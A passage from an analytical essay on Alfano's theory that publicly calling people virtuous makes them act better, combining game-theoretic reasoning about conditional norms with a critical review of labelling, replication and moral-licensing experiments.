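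Nobody can think an endless series of thoughts, and ten-year-olds will not get very far into one. The philosopher David Lewis offered a less demanding account of common knowledge. Roughly, an event creates common knowledge that something is true if it gives everyone reason to believe it and reason to believe that the others have noticed the event. Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, argue that Lewis's account explains what makes an event public, even in a case where the endless series fails to hold. The account suits a classroom well, since the pupils hear the teacher and can see one another listening.

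However, only the fact that the teacher called the pupils tidy becomes common knowledge in the classroom. If they aren't tidy, the claim that they are can at most become common belief, because nobody can know something false.

Common belief may be enough for Alfano's purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Knowledge* describe a cook who mischievously announces to a group of diners that at least one of them has a messy face, when all their faces are clean. Each diner sees only clean faces but can't see her own, so if she believes the cook, she must conclude that hers is messy. They all wipe their faces at once, just as they would if the announcement were true and they saw no other messy face.

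Calling someone good in public doesn't guarantee that the audience will believe it. At a retirement party, everyone hears the manager call the departing accountant generous to a fault, and everyone sees everyone else hear it. But nobody expects anything new of the accountant, since they all know what retirement speeches are like. Alfano leaves out two conditions when he says that labelling someone publicly causes the audience to expect her to act accordingly and creates common knowledge of that expectation. The audience must also believe the label, and the labelled person must believe that they do.

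"Expect" is also ambiguous here. The guests may predict that she will be generous, or think that she should be. Alfano needs the second sense to explain why she feels any pressure, and he quotes Philippa Foot's view that virtues are corrective, each countering some temptation or lack of motivation. He infers that a plausible announcement should be enough to make people demand virtuous behaviour. This seems reasonable for honesty, which people already demand of one another. It is less convincing for courage. If a crowd hears that a woman is brave, they may predict that she will run into a burning house, but few will think that she owes it to them.

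### People who will if others will

Alfano finds a motive for meeting other people's expectations in the work of Cristina Bicchieri, a philosopher who studies social norms. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Norms in the Wild*, Bicchieri understands norms as rules that people prefer to follow on certain conditions. Bicchieri and Sontuoso give two such conditions in *Game theoretic accounts of norms*. A person must expect others to follow the rule (an empirical expectation) and believe that others think people ought to follow it (a normative expectation). Alfano cites an experiment suggesting that about half of people are conditional norm followers in this sense.

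Suppose an office is collecting for a colleague's leaving present. Giving costs £10, and each person would rather keep the money and let the others pay. A conditional norm follower would feel bad about giving nothing, but only if she thought that most of the others were giving and expected her to give too. If that feeling is as unpleasant to her as losing £15, she will give when she expects the others to and keep her money when she doesn't. She now wants to do what the others do rather than get away with paying nothing.

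This makes the collection rather like driving on the right. Drivers don't care much which side of the road they use, as long as everyone uses the same one. Once they all expect one another to drive on the right, no one can do better by switching alone. Game theorists call such a state a Nash equilibrium. Alfano's example is Hitler's decree that Czechoslovakia would drive on the right, a practice that long outlasted the occupation.

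Alfano uses this to predict that labeling a group works better than labeling one person. If someone publicly calls a man charitable, the man learns that others expect him to give, but he learns nothing about whether they will give. If someone publicly calls the whole group charitable, each member has reason to expect the others to give and to think that they expect it of her, which meets both of Bicchieri's conditions. Alfano therefore expects group labels to do the most good, individual labels less, and exhortation or silence the least. He says that each child in the classroom experiment believed that she was tidy, that everyone else was tidy, and that they expected tidiness of her. He infers this from the set-up and cites no measurement of what the children believed.

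### A kitchen fund for ten people

Suppose ten people share an office kitchen, and each can put £5 a week into a jar for tea and coffee. Everyone agrees that people ought to pay if the others do. Each person pays if she expects at least five of the other nine to pay, and otherwise keeps her money.

Nobody paying is an equilibrium, because each person sees no other payers and has no reason to start. Everybody paying is also an equilibrium, because each person sees nine others paying and has no reason to stop. There are no other equilibria. Suppose that k people pay, where k is between 1 and 9. Each payer sees k − 1 others paying, so all the payers will continue only if k is at least 6. Each non-payer sees k people paying, so all the non-payers will stay out only if k is at most 4. No number satisfies both conditions, so in any mixed group somebody will want to change.

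People in an office where nobody pays may therefore be no meaner than people in an office where everybody does, since both groups may have the same preferences but different expectations.

Now the manager announces at a meeting that this is a generous office. If all ten people believe it, each expects the other nine to pay, so they all pay. But the manager doesn't need to convince everyone. If six people pay at first, each sees five others paying and continues, and the other four see six people paying and join in. If only four pay at first, each sees three others paying, and the fund collapses. Some of the six might not believe the announcement themselves. Like Bernanke's more suspicious shareholders, they might pay because they think enough of the others believe it.

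Once everybody pays, the fund can survive losing a few payers. If four people stop for good, the other six still have five fellow payers each, which is just enough. If a fifth person stops, the remaining five have only four fellow payers each, so they stop too. A visitor would think half the office had suddenly become stingy, although only one more person had changed her mind.

Suppose instead that the manager praises only one person, Priya. Her colleagues now expect her to pay, but she has no more reason than before to expect them to pay. If she is purely a conditional norm follower, she still won't pay. Even if the praise changes her self-image so much that she pays regardless of what they do, her colleagues see only one person paying, and they need to see five before they pay too.

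### Problems with the group prediction

Priya's case shows that Alfano overstates what individual labels can do when he argues for publicity. He considers a person who prefers to act virtuously as long as everyone expects it of her "and acts accordingly", and says that labelling her publicly will lead to the equilibrium in which she acts virtuously. But a few pages later he says that labelling one person gives that person no reason to expect others to act, which seems right. If individual labels do work, it must be because they change the person's self-image, because she wants approval whatever others do, or because she already expected the others to behave well.

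The contrast between group and individual labels is also less clear than it looks. Alfano says that labelling a whole group should work better than labelling each individual in it. But if the manager calls each of the ten people generous in front of the rest, everyone hears that everyone else is generous, just as they would with a group label. The table shows which beliefs each kind of praise should produce, assuming that people believe what they hear.

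| Kind of praise | "I am generous" | "Others expect me to give" | "Others will give" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private word to one person about herself | Yes | No | No |
| Public praise of one person | Yes | Yes | No |
| Telling each person privately that the whole group is generous | Probably | No | Yes |
| Public praise of each person in turn | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public praise of the whole group | Probably | Yes | Yes |

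Two rows are marked "probably" because praise of a group may not be praise of every member. "You are a tidy class" could be true because three conscientious children clear up after the rest. A pupil who takes it that way needn't think any better of herself. She may still join in if she is a conditional norm follower, because she expects the others to tidy, but if she only wants a clean classroom, she may leave it to them. So a group label could improve self-image less than an individual one, and could even encourage some people to do nothing.

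The result also depends on who is in the group, because the label makes a lasting difference only when enough people are waiting for one another to pay. If half of the people in the office are conditional norm followers and the other half never pay, no announcement can keep the fund going, because each conditional follower will see at most four others paying. If the other half always pay, the conditional followers will join them as soon as they notice, with or without an announcement.

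Once being called good has led a group to act well, the group may not need to hear it again. Badhwar says that factitious virtue needs constant social reinforcement, but for the ten people in the kitchen, seeing others pay is reinforcement enough. If they paid in sealed envelopes, they would have to rely on the manager's word or a glance at the total. The same kind of reinforcement can also sustain behaviour that isn't good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* describes norms as equilibria supported by self-fulfilling expectations, and notes that some persist although they are inefficient and widely unpopular. The ten people could go on paying for years for coffee that none of them liked.

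A more serious problem is that the manager didn't have to mention generosity. Saying "Nearly everyone here pays into the jar" would have created the same expectations about the fund without describing anyone's character. To the extent that group labels work better because people learn what others will do, their success is evidence that norms influence behavior, and not specifically that being thought virtuous does.

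Alfano could reply that "generous" describes much more than putting coins in a jar. People who think their office is generous may also expect one another to cover shifts or help with a house move, which they would have no reason to expect if they had only been told about the jar. An experimenter could test this by telling one group that its members are generous and another only that most of its members pay, then asking both for a kind of help that nobody had mentioned.

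## Do people act better after being called good?

Nobody seems to have run an experiment quite like that. Psychologists have mostly asked the simpler question of whether people behave better after someone tells them they are tidy, generous or kind. In the published experiments they usually do, for anything from a few minutes to a couple of weeks. But most of these experiments are small and decades old, and some are weaker than Alfano's summaries suggest.

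### The tidy classroom

Miller, Brickman and Bolen studied fifth graders in *Attribution versus persuasion as a means for modifying behavior* (1975). Staff repeatedly called one group tidy, only urged a second to be tidy, and left a third alone. According to a blog post by Cass (2014), each group was a single class, and the treatment lasted eight days. Beforehand, the experimenters gave the pupils a written assignment and told them to put it in the bin afterwards. Only 15 per cent of the class later called tidy did so, compared with 16 per cent of the class later urged to be tidy and 20 per cent of the untreated class. The class called tidy then improved the most. Two weeks later it had kept its lead, while the class urged to be tidy had fallen slightly below the untreated one.

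The figure of 15 per cent shows how false the compliment was. Alfano says a label has to be plausible, but the pupils evidently didn't need much evidence, at least when adults repeated the compliment day after day.

Using one class per condition is a serious weakness. Children in the same class copy one another and share a teacher, so 30 classmates provide less information than 30 children from different schools would. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of children by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the class size and ρ measures how much more alike classmates are than children from different classes. If m is 30 and ρ is 0.1, the class provides about as much information as eight unrelated children. But nobody can estimate ρ from one class per condition. If a popular girl in the tidy class took up tidying that month, the results would look the same as if the label had worked. The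 similar starting figures make it less likely that the classes differed from the beginning, but something could still have happened in one class later.

The researchers also tested whether labels improved second graders' arithmetic. Telling children that they were good at maths, or that they were motivated to do well, improved their results more than urging them to do well or leaving them alone. But a group that only received reinforcement for solving problems also did well, and the tidiness experiment had no such group. In Cass's description, the teacher commended the pupils for not dropping sweet wrappers, which is praise for what they did as much as for what they were like, so ordinary praise might have made them just as tidy.

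### A compliment on the doorstep

The most informative experiment on adults comes from Kraut's *Effects of Social Labeling on Giving to Charity* (1973). Women went door to door in New Haven, Connecticut, collecting for the Heart Association, and gave everyone they spoke to a health leaflet. They also told some donors, chosen at random, that they were generous, and said they wished more of the people they met were as charitable. A week or two later, a young man who didn't know what anyone had been told came to collect for Multiple Sclerosis.

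Kraut had results for 153 people, including 37 donors who had heard the compliment and 62 who had not. Those who had heard it gave the second collector an average of 70 cents, and the others gave 41 cents, a statistically significant difference. Of those who had heard it, 62 per cent gave something, against 47 per cent of the others, but this difference was not significant, even on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. Alfano nevertheless describes the labelled donors as more likely to donate the second time.

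A bigger problem is that the second collector failed to reach 38 per cent of the donors who had heard the compliment, compared with 17 per cent of the other donors. Kraut had assumed in advance that the label would not affect who was out, and perhaps it didn't. But a gap that large would rarely arise by chance, and some people whom a collector had called generous may have avoided the next collector a week later.

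If every donor whom the second collector missed would have given nothing, the proportion giving would be 0.62 × 0.62, or about 38 per cent, of the labelled donors, and 0.83 × 0.47, or about 39 per cent, of the others. The average gifts would be about 43 and 34 cents. This would remove the difference in how many people gave and most of the difference in how much they gave. The assumption is probably too pessimistic, because many of the missed donors really were out.

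Kraut also tested a bad label. The collectors gave a leaflet to some of the people who refused to donate, and said they were giving it even to uncharitable people like them. These people later gave an average of 23 cents, compared with 33 cents for refusers who weren't insulted. Alfano cites Kraut's experiment for its good label, but overlooks this test when he says that bad labels remain unstudied. The difference is in the direction he predicts, but it is not statistically significant, with only 27 people in each group. Kraut suggests that people may have rejected the insult, or that people who rarely gave had little room to give less.

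Kraut's experiment suggests that a compliment can make someone who has just acted well more likely to do so again. The donors had just given money to a stranger, so calling them generous was at worst an exaggeration. But Alfano's theory is about labels that are false when someone first applies them, so his proposal depends on whether a compliment can also improve someone who hasn't acted well. The experiment didn't test this, because nobody told the people who refused to donate that they were generous.

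The study also bears on the debate about stable traits. Among people who heard no label, the correlation between the amounts given to the two charities was only 0.06, even lower than the figure Hartshorne and May found for children's honesty. Among people who heard a label, good or bad, it was 0.64. Kraut warns that these figures exaggerate the effect, because the groups differed in size and the donations were not normally distributed. Still, the labels may have created some of the consistency we would expect from a moral trait. But when the second collector also asked for household goods for Goodwill, the labels had no effect on whether people gave any. Some people told the researchers that they thought of Goodwill as a way to get rid of things they no longer wanted.

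### Praising the child or the deed

Kraut compared a compliment with no compliment, so praise for the act, such as "Thank you, that was kind", might have worked just as well. Joan Grusec and Erica Redler tested this with children in 1980. After a child had helped, an adult told her either that she was a nice person who probably helped whenever she could, or that helping had been a nice thing to do. Alfano reports that ten-year-olds who heard the first remark contributed 350 per cent more on a later occasion than those who heard the second (taken literally, four and a half times as much). He adds that older children are more susceptible to labels, and argues from this that the effect should extend to adults.

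The psychologist Adam Grant summarised the experiment differently in the *New York Times* in 2014. He wrote that praising children's character had no lasting effect at five and worked better than praising their actions at about eight, and that by ten the two worked equally well. Both accounts might be right if the 350 per cent figure comes from one of several measures. But if the difference disappears by ten, the experiment gives no reason to think that praising adults' character works better than praising their good deeds.

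A later experiment supports the idea that eight is the important age. *Cognitive, Affective, and Behavioral Consequences of Praising Altruism* (Mills and Grusec, 1989) compared praise for a child's character, other praise and no praise among eight- and nine-year-olds. Only praise for character increased how much the children shared and improved how they saw themselves. Children of this age may be just starting to think of themselves as having lasting traits, which could make them unusually ready to accept an adult's suggestions about what those traits are.

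Alfano also cites Henderlong and Lepper for the claim that labels work best when they seem sincere and credit people with something they can control. But their review, *The Effects of Praise on Children's Intrinsic Motivation*, covers research on whether praise makes children enjoy a task for its own sake, not whether it makes them kinder. It concludes that praise can increase this motivation, reduce it or leave it unchanged. The benefits it describes depend on the praise being sincere, and a teacher who follows Alfano's advice has to fake sincerity.

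### Dropped cards, towers and televisions

Angelo Strenta and William DeJong's 1981 experiment comes closer to testing a label that people had done nothing to earn. They gave people a short personality test and told some of them that it showed they were kind and thoughtful. A few minutes later, an actor dropped a stack of 500 computer punch cards. *Should You Tell Everyone They're Honest?* (Nautilus, 2018), by the philosopher Christian Miller, reports that the people labelled kind picked up an average of 163.5 cards in 30.1 seconds, while the control group picked up 84.4 in 21.6 seconds. The labelled people stayed about 40 per cent longer but picked up nearly twice as many cards, which suggests that they also worked faster.

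The label may not have changed anyone's view of herself. Hearing that a test has found you kind and thoughtful is pleasant, and a good mood may be enough to make people more helpful. A fairer comparison would use people told they were witty or had good taste. If they picked up fewer cards than the people called kind, the difference would more likely come from the label's moral content.

Roger Jensen and Shirley Moore told some schoolboys that they were cooperative and others that they were competitive. Later that day, the boys played a tower-building game, and those called cooperative placed twice as many blocks. As Nautilus describes it, the experiment compared the two labels only with each other, so the cooperative label may have increased cooperation, the competitive label may have reduced it, or both. Many of the boys had forgotten their label by the time they played, so they can't have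 been consciously following the argument that Alfano reconstructs for the tidy pupil. Their self-image might still have changed, since people often forget where they got an idea about themselves.

Alfano seems to have confused this experiment with another. In his dissertation, he writes that Jensen and Moore called children charitable and measured their donations, and that Grusec and three colleagues studied cooperation and competition in 1978. But Jensen and Moore's title refers to cooperativeness and competitiveness in boys, and Grusec and her colleagues' title refers to altruism. The mistake doesn't affect his argument much, because he cites both experiments only as further cases in which labels worked.

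The more recent studies of adults come from consumer research. *Whatever people say I am, that's what I am* (Cornelissen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2007) describes a method of waiting until people had done something good for the environment for some other reason, then telling them that they cared about the environment. Four studies suggested that people reinterpreted what they had done as a sign of concern and were then likely to act on this new view of themselves. In one, shoppers looking at televisions were told that they were very concerned about the environment. They went on to make greener choices than either a control group or shoppers who had been urged to consider the environment.

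According to Alfano, the label worked especially well when people were distracted, presumably because they had no time to question it. If labels work best on people who aren't thinking carefully, that fits poorly with the part of his theory in which the labelled person works out what everyone else now expects of her.

### Being a voter, a helper or a cheater

More recently, researchers have tested whether a noun works better than a verb. In two experiments published in 2011, Christopher Bryan and colleagues surveyed registered voters just before an election. They asked some people how important it was "to be a voter" and others how important it was "to vote". In California in 2008, official records showed that 95.5 per cent of those who had read the noun voted, compared with 81.8 per cent of those who had read the verb. These percentages correspond to 42 out of 44 people and 36 out of 44,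 a difference of six voters. In a larger experiment in New Jersey the next year, with 214 people, the figures were 89.9 and 79.0 per cent.

A difference of more than ten percentage points from changing a few words would be very surprising, since campaigns work hard for much smaller gains. In 2016, Alan Gerber and colleagues repeated the test in a much larger field experiment and reported a difference of approximately zero. A short, ordinary message encouraging people to vote did better than either wording. Bryan's team objected that the later experiment took place in low-profile primary elections, where being a voter might mean less to people. In 2019, Bryan and two colleagues argued that researchers who repeat an experiment can make a real effect disappear through their choices of design and analysis. That is possible, but a parent or teacher cannot rely on an effect that depends so much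 on the type of election and the method of analysis.

Bryan and other colleagues applied the same idea to dishonesty in 2013. They asked people to think of a number from one to ten and promised them $5 if it was even. They had told some people that they wanted to know how common *cheating* was, and others how common *cheaters* were. Half of the first group claimed to have thought of an even number, compared with about a fifth of the second. People tend to think of odd numbers, so a fifth is roughly what one would expect if everybody told the truth. In 2014, Bryan and colleagues reported that children aged three to six helped more when an adult had talked about "being a helper" rather than "helping".

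These studies are often grouped with the labelling experiments, but the researchers don't tell the children that they are helpers. The noun suggests a kind of person the children could become by helping, just as "cheater" names a kind of person someone could avoid becoming by telling the truth. If the results are sound, they support Badhwar's point that people want to live up to an idea of themselves, but they don't show that people act well because they believe they are already good. They also make it harder to argue that exhortation failed in the tidy classroom because it hinted that the pupils were untidy. Asking a child to be a helper could equally hint that she isn't one yet, but it seems to have worked.

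### Self-image or audience?

Kraut's experiment poses a problem for Alfano's suspicion that self-image needs the support of other people's expectations. The donor heard the compliment at her front door, usually without an audience, and the second collector was a stranger with no apparent way of knowing about it. The compliment also could not have made her expect others to give, because the first collector said she wished more people were as charitable, which implied that most were not. A conditional norm follower would have had slightly less reason to give after hearing that.

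Kraut also tested whether labels made people more sensitive to approval. The second collector sometimes presented himself as a volunteer who had worked with disabled people for years, and sometimes as an office worker sent by his employer. The volunteer seemed more likely to be pleased by a donation or disappointed by a refusal. If labels worked by making people care more about such reactions, the compliment should have had a larger effect when the volunteer called. People gave more to the volunteer, but the label did not detectably change how much more they gave him. The test was weak because each group had only 11 to 32 people, and the volunteer may simply have been more persuasive.

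The best evidence that self-image matters comes from Burger and Caldwell's *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect* (2003), which measured self-image directly. The researchers asked people to sign a petition about homelessness and paid some of them a dollar. Those who were paid were less likely to see themselves as altruistic, and two days later they were less willing to help with a food drive. Telling some participants that they were helpful had the opposite effect. The payment result is more revealing because the dollar gave people another explanation for their good deed without anyone criticising them, and it is hard to see how it could have changed what others expected of them two days later.

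Kraut suggests that a compliment might also work by making people notice a small donation that most would otherwise soon forget. They may then decide that they are generous because of what they have just done, not because of the collector's opinion. This would explain why so many of the successful experiments praised people who had just acted well. It would also make labelling much less useful to Alfano, because a compliment could not work this way on someone who has done nothing generous.

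None of these experiments compared the same label given in private and in public, so Alfano's requirement that labels be public rests on his theory rather than on a direct test. Christian Miller writes in Nautilus that psychologists still have no widely accepted explanation of why labels work. It may be because people come to believe the label, he says, or only because they know that others believe it.

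The same is true of his prediction that labelling a group works better than labelling its members one by one. The tidy classroom study can't confirm it, because no other class heard its pupils praised individually. Alfano also cites a 1982 study by Allen, in which viewers expressed a stronger intention to save energy after a television advertisement told them that American consumers were willing to help solve the energy problem. But intending to save energy is much easier than saving it, and as Alfano describes it, the study had no comparison group whose members were told the same thing about themselves as individuals.

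### How large is the effect, and how reliable?

In 2018, Alfano criticised others for relying on experiments with about 20 people per group. Such experiments mislead because a difference between two groups of 20 is statistically significant only if it is at least about 0.64 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how widely individuals vary. If a compliment really raises generosity by 0.3 standard deviations, an experiment of this size would detect the effect only about 15 per cent of the time, and whenever it did, it would make the effect look more than twice as large as it is. If journals mostly publish significant results, readers will see many impressive successes and few of the failures.

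The reports of doubled blocks and nearly doubled cards may be partly due to this. Kraut's main comparison, with 37 and 62 people, has larger groups than the experiments Alfano criticised, but his groups of people who refused to donate are not much larger than theirs. The tidiness experiment is weaker, since it has only one class in each condition. In one unpublished series of experiments, telling people that they had a certain trait affected how they rated a task but had little reliable effect on what they did. There seems to be no large preregistered replication of the classroom experiment, in which researchers commit to a method and an analysis before collecting data, and no meta-analysis on the effects of calling people virtuous.

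Larger experiments offer some support for the related claim that people give more when a request draws on their sense of who they are. Kessler and Milkman (2016) analysed fundraising experiments by the American Red Cross, in which appeals brought in more donations when they reminded people that they had given before. The experiments were large enough that the result is unlikely to be a fluke. But the reminder was true, and the people who received it had already shown that they were willing to give.

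The evidence therefore best supports a modest effect on people who have recently done something good. Telling them that they are the kind of person who does such things will probably make them somewhat more likely to do something similar over the next few days. The effect is likely much smaller than the old experiments suggest, and for adults it may be no greater than that of thanking them warmly. The evidence that false praise improves people who haven't acted well is much weaker. It comes mainly from one untidy class and from people who picked up punch cards a few minutes after getting a flattering test result.

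In the experiments on moral labels, the longest follow-up came about two weeks after the praise. A child who is still tidy then may have started to form a habit, or may still remember the praise. To tell which, researchers would have to follow people for months and see what they did in places where nobody had praised them. The evidence has a particularly large gap on honesty, the virtue for which Alfano most needs a substitute, because none of these experiments called people honest and then gave them a chance to lie.

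## When does moral praise fail or backfire?

A woman who hears that she is generous may give more because she wants to stay generous, or less because she feels she has nothing left to prove. Psychologists call the second reaction moral licensing, in which people behave worse after acting well, or after something else has made them think well of themselves. If licensing is common, calling people virtuous could make them worse. Alfano addressed this problem in his dissertation after sceptical questions from the philosopher Joshua Knobe, and he discusses three sets of experiments that seem to count against his view.

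### Credentials before a hiring decision

Monin and Miller reported the earliest experiments in *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (2001). They asked one group of Princeton students to judge five blatantly sexist statements, such as "Most women are not really smart". A second group judged the same statements with "some" in place of "most", which made them harder to reject, and a third group judged none. All the students then imagined running a cement company and said whether a sales job visiting building sites would suit a man or a woman better.

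On a seven-point scale, where 4 meant that sex made no difference and higher scores favoured hiring a man, the men who had judged the "most" statements averaged 5.1, compared with 4.4 and 4.6 in the other two groups. Women's answers hardly differed between groups. Another 39 men only rated how ambiguous the statements were, and they showed no such shift, so the men in the main experiment were probably reacting to rejecting the sexist statements, not just to reading them.

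In the second experiment, 132 students first chose one of five applicants for a consulting job. The best qualified was a white woman, a black man or a white man, depending on the group, and the other four were always white men. Most students chose the best applicant. The students then answered either the question about the cement company or one about a vacancy in a police force with racist officers. Those whose best applicant had been a woman or a black man favoured a man or a white officer slightly more, at 4.8 compared with 4.4. Monin and Miller point out that choosing an obviously superior candidate is hardly evidence of being unprejudiced, but the students acted as if it were.

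Alfano doesn't discuss the third experiment, although it bears most directly on his theory. Of the thirty students who took part, some made both decisions for the same experimenter, and others made the second for a new experimenter who, as far as they knew, would never see the first. These two groups averaged 4.9 and 4.8, compared with 4.2 for students without credentials. Monin and Miller concluded that credentials work at least partly by reassuring people about themselves. But with about ten students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference between the first two groups.

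Later attempts to replicate these experiments have mostly failed. A multi-site replication of the first found an effect of 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.87 among the men in the original. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, repeated the second online and analysed answers from 932 people. Credentials made almost no difference to the choice of police officer. In the cement company scenario, people who had been given the chance to pick a woman favoured men less than the control group did, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. If that result is sound, people were being consistent, as Alfano would hope.

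### Jeans and stories about oneself

Uzma Khan and Ravi Dhar summarise one of their 2006 experiments in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Giving Consumers License to Enjoy Luxury*. Participants who imagined agreeing to volunteer for a charity were then more likely than others to choose designer jeans over a vacuum cleaner in an imaginary purchase. Khan and Dhar think the imagined good deed improved people's view of themselves, which made an indulgence easier to justify. According to The Wise Marketer's *Why charity often leads to luxury purchases*, they found no such effect when the good deed was something like community service imposed for a driving offence, which gives a person little reason to think well of herself.

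Alfano doubts that undergraduates saw the vacuum cleaner as the virtuous choice. Buying jeans isn't a vice either, so the experiment is better evidence about treats than about bad behaviour.

The first experiment in Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin's *Sinning Saints and Saintly Sinners* (2009) is the most troubling for Alfano, because it led people to describe themselves as virtuous. As National Geographic's *Our moral thermostat* explains, the researchers told 46 students that the study was about handwriting. Each student copied nine words and used them in a story about themselves. Some got positive words like "caring" and "generous", some got negative words like "greedy" and "selfish", and the rest got neutral words like "book" and "keys". Later they could give up to $10 to a charity. Students who had used the positive words offered about $1 on average, and those who had used the negative words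 offered $5.30, according to Live Science's *Saints & Sinners Both Find Moral Balance*.

Each group had about 15 students, so a few unusually large donations could have produced much of that gap. Blanken and colleagues later repeated the experiment with larger samples and, according to Xiao and colleagues, found no evidence that people who wrote positively about themselves gave less than people who wrote neutrally.

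### Alfano's reply

Alfano answers that none of these participants received a plausible compliment in public. They had a chance to think better of themselves, but no reason to believe that anybody now expected more of them. He adds that Monin and Miller, like Khan and Dhar, studied role-play rather than real choices. Given the instructions, he says, the people who preferred a man or a white officer were arguably right. He concludes that a good self-image may license bad behaviour on its own, and that other people's expectations are needed to restrain it.

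The instructions can't explain the original results, because people with and without credentials read the same instructions. But they do make it less clear that anyone behaved badly. Monin and Miller suggest that credentials make people more comfortable saying what they think, not more eager to favour a man. A student who sincerely believed that the building trade would treat a saleswoman unfairly may just have become more candid. This part of the reply doesn't apply to the handwriting experiment, where students wrote about themselves and then decided how much to give.

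Alfano's main claim, that self-image needs an audience, also fits poorly with his own evidence. Kraut's donors were usually complimented without an audience, yet the compliment seems to have made them more generous. If thinking well of oneself without an audience tends to license bad behaviour, they should have given less.

Burger and Caldwell found that people paid for a good deed were less willing to help later. Khan and Dhar found that an imposed good deed didn't make people more likely to choose a luxury afterwards. In both experiments, people had an outside explanation for the good deed and so less reason to take credit for it. Yet the first suggests that taking credit leads to more help, and the second that it leads to more indulgence, so a change in self-image evidently doesn't determine by itself what people do next.

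### Licensing with and without an audience

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, give a better idea of how common licensing is. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies and estimated the effect at 0.31 standard deviations, but the effect was larger in published studies than in unpublished ones. This suggests that some studies that failed to find licensing were never published. *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* (Kuper and Bott, 2019) corrected for this with two methods, which gave estimates of 0.18 and −0.05. The negative estimate would mean that good deeds very slightly tend to lead to more good deeds.

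None of this tests Alfano's claim that an audience prevents licensing. The best available test is *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of 115 studies with 21,770 participants. Two coders recorded whether anyone could see what the participants did. In the "some observation" studies, other people were in the room but did not watch directly. The table shows the average licensing effect in standard deviations, before and after correction for publication bias.

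| Who could see the participant's choice? | Number of effects | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70 | 0.13 | About 0 |
| Some observation | 38 | 0.27 | About 0 |
| Explicit observation | 11 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

An effect of 0.51 is substantial. It would mean that the average person who had done a good deed behaved worse than about 70 per cent of the control group. Licensing was also stronger in person than online, which may help explain why many recent replications have failed, including the one in *Failure to replicate moral licensing and moral cleansing in an online experiment* (Rotella and Barclay, 2020). The original findings may also have been wrong.

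These results count against both parts of Alfano's reply. The corrected licensing effect is close to zero for unobserved people, although he thought self-image alone could license bad behaviour. Licensing is concentrated where somebody is watching, which is where he expected people to show restraint.

This should not be treated as a refutation, for several reasons. The observed group contains only 11 effects from 546 people, and the corrected estimate could plausibly lie anywhere between 0 and 0.79. The comparison is between different studies, which may have differed in other ways. Most importantly, an experimenter who sees someone do a good deed hasn't announced that the person is good or asked for more good deeds. Alfano could fairly say that watching is not the same as expecting, but that distinction leaves his claim untested and weakens the argument that publicity is a safeguard.

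Rotella and colleagues suggest that people relax because a good reputation is easier to keep than to earn. Suppose that a woman's colleagues will start to think of her as generous only if she gives on six occasions out of ten, but will then keep that opinion as long as she gives on three. If she cares only about her reputation, and someone persuades them that she is generous, she now has reason to give only three times. She may rise to three if she had been giving once because six seemed too much trouble, or drop to three if she had been giving six times to impress them.

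On this view, a public label would do the most good for people who deserve it least, but it is also least plausible when applied to them, and Alfano says that implausible labels don't work. People who already behave well are the most likely to accept the compliment and to have colleagues who believe it, but they also have some room to behave less well. This problem is much smaller if they care about the people they help and not only about their reputation.

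The kind of misconduct matters too. In *Letting People Off the Hook*, Effron and Monin (2010) found that observers excused a blatant wrong more readily when it was unrelated to the person's earlier good deeds than when it was in the same area, which made the person look like a hypocrite. So a man everyone calls generous may find it hard to be openly stingy, as Alfano would predict, but easier to get away with being rude to a waiter.

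Some people also look for this protection in advance. Merritt, Effron and colleagues (2012), in *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials*, found that participants who expected to do something that might look racist first tried to show that they weren't racist. Someone like that would welcome a public compliment for the wrong reason, as protection against looking racist later.

### When the praised person fails

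Praise can also backfire when the person believes it and then falls short. Claudia Mueller and Carol Dweck's 1998 experiments are the best-known evidence, although they concern ability, not morality. Fifth graders solved some puzzles and heard that they had done well. The experimenter told some that they must be clever and others that they must have worked hard. The children then tried much harder puzzles and heard that they had done badly. Those praised for being clever enjoyed the puzzles less than those praised for effort, were less keen to continue and did worse on a final set that was no harder than the first. When the researchers asked the children to report their scores to a pupil at another school, almost 40 per cent of those praised for being clever exaggerated, a much higher share than in the effort group.

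If that last result is reliable, a flattering label led children to lie to protect it, which should worry anyone who hopes to improve character with compliments. But Yue Li and Timothy Bates later ran similar experiments with several hundred Chinese schoolchildren and found little support for the claim that praising intelligence harms children's performance after failure. Researchers attempting replications have given much less attention to the lying than to the performance on puzzles.

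A 2020 study by Emily Foster-Hanson and colleagues offers a closer parallel to moral praise. They asked some four- and five-year-olds to "be helpers" and others "to help", then studied what happened when the children tried to help and failed. In one experiment, the children acted out scenes that went well and scenes that went badly, such as spilling milk while trying to pour it. After the failures, those asked to be helpers had more negative attitudes. In another, the children ran into difficulties while really trying to help, and those asked to be helpers then helped less. The earlier studies, in which asking children to be helpers had worked better than asking them to help, hadn't included such setbacks.

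Alfano's reconstruction of the tidy pupil's reasoning makes this easy to understand. One of her premises is "If I am tidy, then I shall act tidily". If she leaves a mess, that premise leads her to conclude that she isn't tidy after all:

- If I am tidy, then I shall act tidily.
- I have not acted tidily.
- Hence, I am not tidy.

A child who believes she is tidy might keep that label after making a mess by treating the mess as an exception. That is reasonable for a low-fidelity virtue like tidiness or generosity, but much less so for honesty. A child who believes she is honest and then tells a lie has to give up the label, excuse the lie or pretend she never told it. So labels are easiest to lose for the high-fidelity virtues, where Alfano needs them most.

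Praise for a particular act carries less risk of this kind. "You went to a lot of trouble to help him" is still true even if the child is selfish the next day.

### Do vice labels make people worse?

Alfano expects people who are called vicious to want to behave viciously. Kraut's 1973 test of a bad label was inconclusive. Monin and Miller cite another test from the same year in the introduction to the article that Alfano criticises.

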